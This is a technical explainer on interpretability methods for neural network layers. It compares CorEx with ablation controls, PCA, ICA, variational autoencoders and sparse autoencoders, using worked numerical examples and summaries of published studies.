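The redundancy condition is still a useful test. An analyst can estimate each factor from two random halves of its units and check whether the estimates agree. For the ten Gaussian units, the two estimates correlate at 0.90. A factor that depends on one unusual unit would fail, and so would one based on synergy, such as whether two independent coins match.

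### Shared information is not use

A factor can pass all of these tests without affecting the network's output. Suppose the next step in the network adds the first five of the ten Gaussian units and subtracts the other five. The factor cancels out, and only the units' private noise remains. CorEx would correctly report 3.64 nats of TC, but the output would contain no information about the factor.

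In this case, deleting the first five units by setting them to their mean of zero would break the cancellation and make the output depend strongly on the factor. An analyst might then conclude that the network uses the factor, when the deletion created that dependence.

Deletion also removes the private part of each unit's activation, which may contain information that a real network uses. A more precise intervention subtracts only the factor's contribution, 0.8·Y, from each unit. The analyst can compare this with removing only the private part. If only the second change damages the output, the network uses these units for something other than the factor.

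The replacement value matters too. A unit that normally varies between 4 and 6 never outputs zero, so setting it to zero may cause damage unrelated to the information it carries. Replacing it with its mean is milder. Copying the whole group's activations from a random input keeps the pattern within the group realistic but removes its connection to the current input.

### Controls for an ablation

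Deleting almost any large part of a network lowers its accuracy, so an accuracy loss means little without a comparison. Kerby and colleagues' MNIST experiments, for instance, did not compare their deletions with deletions of random groups. An analyst should choose the groups using one set of inputs, write down which outputs ought to change, and measure the damage on other inputs.

| Comparison | How to set it up | What equal damage would suggest |
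|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Same layer and size, with similar activation levels, variances and outgoing weights | The layer has simply lost capacity |
| Group chosen by PCA | Units with the largest weights on a leading principal component | Variance identifies the units as well as TC does |
| Group chosen by single-unit correlation | Units that individually correlate most with the output of interest | The analyst did not need a model of their joint dependence |
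| Group of another factor | Same size, from the same CorEx model | The effect is not specific to this factor |
| Unrelated inputs | Same deletion, on inputs where the factor should not matter | The units serve a general purpose |

The test needs many random groups, because some will happen to contain important units. If an analyst tests 20 factors on 20 kinds of input, about 20 of the 400 results will look significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction lowers the significance level to 0.05/400. Reaching that level by ranking the real group against random ones takes at least 7,999 random groups, so testing a few predictions chosen in advance is usually better.

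Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why random controls alone can mislead. They studied circuits, sets of network parts that seem to be responsible for a task, in five language models and six tasks. They found each circuit with 1,000 examples and tested it on 200 others. They compared how much accuracy fell when they deleted the circuit with how much it fell when they deleted random sets of the same size and mix of parts.

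For most tasks, deleting the task's circuit, made of attention heads and whole blocks of units, did more damage than deleting a random set. But on average, deleting a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of these circuits consisted largely of the same blocks, so most of the damage came from deleting parts that several tasks needed.

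Circuits made of individual units were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but less consistent. The units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example. The main conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means instead of zeros.

These circuits are not CorEx factors, and the study did not compare separately trained networks, but its design would suit CorEx well. For example, if deleting the group labeled "four or nine" hurts performance on zeros and sevens as much as on fours and nines, then the network uses the group but the label is wrong.

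### When redundancy hides an effect

If deleting a factor's units doesn't change the output, that doesn't prove the network ignores the factor. Suppose twenty units carry the factor, each with the same correlation as before, and CorEx lists only ten of them. Together, the twenty units account for 97.3% of the factor's variance. After the ten listed units are deleted, the other ten still account for 94.7%, so the output might barely change even if it depends entirely on the factor.

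This problem is particularly serious for CorEx because it favours redundant groups, and the more units carry the same information, the less each one matters. Later layers can also compensate for what is removed, which researchers call the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such cases as overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own, and recommends more targeted interventions.

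One approach is to delete the units in order of their mutual information with the factor and plot the damage against the number deleted. If the units are redundant, the damage may stay small at first and then rise sharply. Each random group should contain the same number of units as the group it is compared with, because deleting most of a layer will cause damage whichever units are chosen.

The analyst can also change the factor instead of deleting it. They take two inputs with different factor values and compute the change in each unit that the factor model predicts for that difference. They then shift the first input's activations by those amounts in every unit that carries the factor, including units outside the listed group. If the network uses the factor, its output for the first input should move towards its output for the second. As a control, the analyst can shift each unit by the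 same amount but randomise the directions.

Such a shift can still mislead by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The analyst should therefore check that the altered activations resemble those from real inputs and that small shifts have effects in the same direction as large ones.

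## Deciding between CorEx and other ways of finding features

An analyst can run the same shuffles, refits and ablations on a factor from any method. But the methods optimise different quantities, so they can return different factors for the same layer, all of them stable and well above chance. The choice of method depends on what the analyst wants a factor to capture.

### Four objectives on one layer

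Suppose a layer has 21 units. The first ten share a factor Y₁ and the next ten share a factor Y₂. As before, each of these units is 0.8 times its factor plus 0.6 times its own noise, which gives it a variance of 1. The two factors have a correlation of 0.2. Unit 21 is independent of the others and has a variance of 100.

The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the single high-variance unit, here unit 21, as in the earlier example. The second component, with a variance of 8.04, adds up the other twenty units. The third, with a variance of 5.48, subtracts one group from the other. Rescaling every unit to a variance of 1 moves unit 21 to third place, but PCA still returns the sum and the difference of the groups instead of the groups themselves. An analyst could rotate the components to recover the groups, but would need a criterion other than variance to choose the rotation.

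Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for weighted sums of the units that are as independent as possible. It needs non-Gaussian signals. Purely Gaussian data give no unique answer, because once the sum and the difference have the same variance, every rotation of them is also independent. If Y₁, Y₂ and unit 21 are non-Gaussian and the analyst asks for three outputs, ICA should return unit 21 and close approximations of the two factors. The approximations cannot be exact because the factors are correlated and most ICA algorithms force their outputs to be uncorrelated. Ignoring noise, each output can still correlate 0.995 with its factor, or 0.95 if the factors had a correlation of 0.6.

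The information bottleneck compresses the activations into a summary Y that keeps information about a chosen target T:

maximise I(Y;T) − β·I(X;Y)

Here β is the penalty for each bit that Y stores. If T is an output that depends only on unit 21, the summary keeps unit 21 and drops both groups. If T depends only on the first factor, the summary keeps the first group. Without a target, only the penalty remains, so the best summary is a constant. *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) describes anchoring as a combination of CorEx and a multivariate form of the bottleneck. An anchored factor keeps information about its anchor, such as the word "diabetes" in medical records, and also explains dependence among the other words.

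CorEx uses total correlation (TC), which is 7.30 nats for the layer. Unit 21 contributes none of it. TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) is 0.02 nats for the two group factors, because they are correlated, and zero for the sum and difference, so minimising it alone would not select the groups. Linear CorEx reverses this order by penalising units with several factors, which raises the totals to 0.11 nats for the group factors and 0.99 for the sum and difference. CorEx finds the groups here because it assumes that each unit has one factor.

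### A variational autoencoder as a form of CorEx

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an input into a probability distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from values drawn from that distribution. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018) showed in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* that training a VAE can amount to fitting CorEx with neural networks in place of discrete or linear factors.

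They start from the one-layer objective, TC(X;Y) − TC(Y). If the encoder draws each factor separately, this equals the layer's contribution L from the earlier account of stacked layers:

TC(X;Y) − TC(Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X)

Gao and colleagues read this as an information bottleneck without labels. Each observed variable serves as a target, and the second sum is the price of storage. Neither sum is easy to compute for a neural encoder, so they bound both:

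I(Xᵢ;Y) ≥ H(Xᵢ) + E[log q(Xᵢ|Y)]

I(Yⱼ;X) ≤ E[KL(p(yⱼ|X) ‖ r(yⱼ))]

In the first bound, q is the decoder's prediction of one variable, which on average cannot beat the true conditional distribution. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and r is a fixed reference distribution for the factor. Together they give

TC(X;Y) − TC(Y) ≥ Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) + E[log q(X|Y)] − E[KL(p(y|X) ‖ r(y))]

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other two are the VAE's usual objective if the decoder predicts each variable separately from the factors and r is a standard Gaussian. As a check, a VAE that models the data perfectly reaches an objective of −H(X), and adding the sum of the variables' separate entropies gives TC(X), the most CorEx can explain.

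The match depends on the decoder. If the decoder can learn a separate noise level for each unit, storing unit 21 in the example brings no net gain, because the improvement in reconstruction equals the number of nats needed to store it. But many VAEs minimise squared error, which fixes the same noise level for every unit. With that level at 1, ignoring unit 21 adds about 50 nats per input to the loss, while storing it adds less than 3. The VAE then stores unit 21 first, much as PCA would. The bound on the CorEx objective still holds, but it is very loose.

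A VAE may also learn not to use its hidden variables if its decoder is flexible enough to model the data without them. The CorEx objective gives a score of zero to factors that carry no information about X.

Gao and colleagues also trained a model with two stacked layers on MNIST, without labels. The top layer, a single variable with ten values, sorted the digits with 85% accuracy. Changing the two most informative variables in the layer below altered a digit's width and rotation.

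AnchorVAE lowers the penalty for storing information in a few chosen factors, so the network tends to store more in them. The related β-VAE applies the same penalty to all factors. With AnchorVAE, the analyst chooses how many factors to favour but not what they represent, because it doesn't tie factors to particular words or units the way anchors do in the topic version of CorEx.

Gao and colleagues tested a model with 2,048 hidden variables on photographs of faces, halving the penalty on the information carried by five of them. These five became the most informative, and changing them altered skin colour, face direction, smile, hair and lighting. In an ordinary VAE, the two most informative variables each mixed two such properties. The researchers judged this by looking at altered pictures, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

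### Independence among the factors

Several VAE variants penalise TC, but among the hidden variables instead of the inputs. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both do this to obtain disentangled factors, meaning factors that each track one source of variation. Gao and colleagues derive FactorVAE's objective from a bound on

TC(X;Y) − β·TC(Y), with β > 1

A low TC(Y) does not show that the factors explain anything, since several independent random numbers would also have a TC(Y) of zero. Penalizing TC(Y) more heavily by raising β can also make the answer worse. In the 21-unit layer, the true factors have a TC of 0.02 nats, while the sum and the difference have a TC of zero, so a higher β favors the wrong pair more strongly.

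*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no purely statistical objective can avoid this problem in general. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible functions can scramble the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while their joint distribution stays the same. A model built on the scrambled factors produces the same data as the original, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models.

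The earlier twenty-unit example, in which a rotation mixes the factors, is the simplest case the theorem covers. Linear ICA rules out such rotations by assuming the factors are non-Gaussian, but that assumption doesn't help with the nonlinear mixing that the theorem also allows.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random starts. The random start and penalty strength mattered more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The penalties generally reduced TC among values sampled from the encoder. But analysts usually use the encoder's means, and for most methods the TC among those rose as the penalty grew.

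The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data with arbitrary models, but the researchers say that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit. CorEx mainly assumes that the observed variables are meaningful as they stand and that each depends mostly on one factor. Linear CorEx uses this assumption to rule out rotated factors. The variational version has no penalty that favours one factor per unit, so the theorem is a bigger problem for it. Even Linear CorEx's assumption is doubtful for a transformer's residual stream, where the coordinates may be arbitrary.

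### How a sparse autoencoder differs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector x from a list of latents f:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b

Here σ sets low values to zero, and b and c are fixed offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, usually with a penalty or a hard limit on the number of active latents. Each latent has its own direction in the layer, and that direction can involve every unit. There can be many more latents than units.

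Both methods rely on sparsity, but in an SAE each input activates few latents, while in CorEx each unit belongs to few factors, and a factor can be relevant to every input. CorEx also ignores information that only one unit carries, so a good set of factors may reconstruct the layer badly. In the 21-unit example, two factors explain almost all the dependence but carry no information about unit 21, which accounts for 100 of the layer's total variance of 120. An SAE that left out unit 21 would have a very large reconstruction error.

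### When a narrow SAE merges features

An SAE with too few latents handles correlated features poorly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this using an SAE with a single latent and two artificial features, each a direction in a 50-dimensional space. The two directions were perpendicular, so any link between the features had to come from when they were active.

| Relationship between the features | What the single latent learned |
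|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature only |
| The second appears only with the first | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | A mixture with a weak sparsity penalty, the first alone with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | The first, minus some of the second |

A short calculation reproduces the second row. Suppose the SAE encodes and decodes with one direction, tilted by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second. The first feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and together with the second on 5%. The average squared error is

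0.20·sin²θ + 0.05·(1 − sin 2θ)

With no tilt, the latent matches the first feature exactly and the error is 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the tilt is about 13 degrees and the direction contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, because the SAE rebuilds both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

To look for hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same tokens. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature, adding a new latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They measured how much of the change in the old latents lay along the new ones, and subtracted the amount that lay along 64 random directions.

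In SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and ordinary training changes could also favour the high-variance directions. In one case study, Chanin and colleagues added a latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

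The results of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, are broadly consistent with hedging. As correlations between features grew, most SAEs explained more of the variance, but classifiers that used their latents to detect the true features became less accurate. Correlation had a smaller effect than superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

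Hedging can also occur in CorEx. With only one factor allowed for the 21 units, a factor that follows Y₁ exactly explains 3.77 nats, while one tilted six degrees towards Y₂ explains 3.82 nats. The remedy is to allow more factors in CorEx or more latents in an SAE, but this has a drawback for SAEs.

### Hierarchical SAEs

A wide SAE may suffer from absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for American cities may stay off for New York because a New York latent is active. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. But each small inner set is a narrow SAE, so it hedges more.

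Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the inner sets of latents less weight in training. They used five nested sets, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and trained ten SAEs at each weighting. When the weight was multiplied by about 0.75 at each step inwards, the SAEs did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several measures. The researchers do not expect one weighting to suit every feature.

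In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead attached a small SAE to every general latent. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent is active, and then at most one of its own latents can be active. For example, a parent latent for marriage had separate sublatents for divorce and engagement. This design suits mutually exclusive features, which two-valued CorEx factors handle badly.

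On a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token in each language. The hierarchical SAE's English and French sets differed by 8.4 latents on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. The gain is modest, and the hierarchical SAE had extra latents. Its hierarchy also comes from the architecture, whereas CorEx adds a layer only if the factors below it depend on one another.

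### Grouping latents after training

Other methods leave the SAE as it is and group its latents afterwards. The simplest link latents that tend to be active together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used 106,360 scenes to compute correlations between 384 latents in a driving model, and linked pairs whose correlation passed a threshold (0.35 in the main analysis). It treated each connected set of at least three latents as a cluster. This can put two unrelated latents in the same cluster because both are linked to a third.

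The choice of pairwise measure also matters. Suppose a general latent is active on 20% of inputs and a specific one on 1%, always together with the general one. Their correlation is only 0.20, below the driving study's threshold. Their normalised pointwise mutual information is 0.35. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also considers conditional occurrence, the larger of the two probabilities that one latent is active given the other. This equals 1 here, so it detects the hierarchy. But it does not adjust for how common each latent is, so a latent that is active almost everywhere would score highly with nearly every other.

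Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for groups that jointly represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature or colour. An SAE often splits such a quantity into latents that each cover part of its range. These latents may rarely be active together, so links based on positive correlation would miss them. The researchers fitted an Ising model, which comes from physics and gives every pair a coupling:

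p(x) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ )

Here xᵢ records whether latent i is active, hᵢ sets how common it is, and Jᵢⱼ is positive for pairs that tend to occur together and negative for pairs that exclude each other. On synthetic data with known shapes, the couplings Jᵢⱼ formed blocks that matched the true groups, and decoding each block recovered the shape. Bhalla and colleagues warn that latents with mixed roles make the approach unreliable on real models, but they consider this kind of analysis the best current option.

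Unlike CorEx, an Ising model handles mutually exclusive latents naturally, but it has no hidden factors, so the analyst must still cluster the couplings. It also misses exclusive-or relationships because it models only pairwise interactions.

Latents can also be grouped by meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the standard SAE objective from a topic model in which many small contributions from different topics add up to a document's representation. The derivation assumes that the topics' strengths are independent given the document's mix of topics. Girrbach and Akata learn which words go with each latent, then use k-means to merge latents with similar words. They report more coherent topics than strong baselines on text and images.

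In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model write a short description of each of 36,864 latents, then mapped the descriptions by similarity. The map helps an analyst browse, but they demonstrated it only on examples. Latents with similar descriptions may never be active together, and CorEx would have no basis for linking them. It could link latents that always occur together, even if their descriptions are very different.

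### Should an analyst fit CorEx to SAE latents?

There are good reasons to try CorEx on SAE latents. The latents are numerous and mostly inactive, which suits the fast topic version of CorEx. They are also more plausible as separate variables than the coordinates of a residual stream. CorEx would return groups of latents with a score for each group, whereas pairwise methods return a long list of links.

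Some SAE latents are not sparse, however. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many form opposite pairs, with one latent for the positive side of a direction and one for the negative side. If each is active on 45% of tokens and they are never active together, the pair has a TC of 0.62 bits, not far below the earlier figure of 0.73 bits for ten variables that always occur together on 1% of inputs. Unless an analyst first combines each opposite pair into one signed variable, the top factors may just rediscover these pairs. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents often carry meaningful information, such as a token's position in its sentence, so deleting them would lose some of that information.

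Rare latents have the opposite problem. The driving study dropped 125 of its 384 latents because each was active on less than 0.5% of scenes, although a latent just under that limit would still be active on about 530 scenes. CorEx would not need a fixed cut-off, but its score gives rare groups little weight.

CorEx would also inherit the SAE's mistakes:

- If hedging has merged two correlated features into one latent, CorEx cannot separate them, and the dependence between them disappears from the table.
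- Absorption can hide a link completely. In the earlier example of a general and a specific latent, it could reduce their conditional occurrence from 1 to 0, although the underlying features always occur together.
- Some SAEs activate a fixed number of latents on every input. With 32 active latents chosen at random from many thousands, this rule alone creates about 3.8 bits of TC. That dependence is spread over all the latents and points to no group.

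Correlation between features may also limit what the SAE learns, before CorEx is applied to its latents. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a training algorithm with theoretical guarantees could recover all the features only if they occurred together rarely enough. The groups of features most relevant to CorEx may therefore be the ones an SAE represents worst.

No published study appears to have applied CorEx to SAE latents, so we don't yet know how it compares with these grouping methods. A fair first test would be to train several SAEs on synthetic features with known groups, then compare CorEx with pairwise clustering and an Ising model. For now, pairwise methods are the safer starting point, and CorEx is worth adding if the links they find seem to form larger groups.

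### Matching the method to the question

An analyst who already has labels or a comparison in mind may not need any of these groupings. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what a language model would learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so they tested directly which SAE latents differed between the two sets. Methods such as CorEx are more useful when the analyst doesn't know what to compare.

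| Question | Method | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which directions contain most of the variation in this layer? | PCA | The scale of each unit |
| Which independent signals could have mixed to produce these activations? | ICA | Signals that are non-Gaussian and nearly independent |
| What does the layer keep about a known target? | Information bottleneck | The choice of target |
| Which units vary together, and which few factors account for it? | CorEx | Units that are meaningful one by one |
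| Which hidden variables could generate activations like these? | VAE | The decoder, and assumptions that rule out scrambled factors |
| Which features are present on this particular input? | SAE | Sparse features and a suitable number of latents |
| Which SAE latents occur together or exclude each other? | Pairwise links or an Ising model | Latents that are active often enough to measure |
| Which SAE latents have similar meanings? | Clustering by words or descriptions | The accuracy of those words or descriptions |
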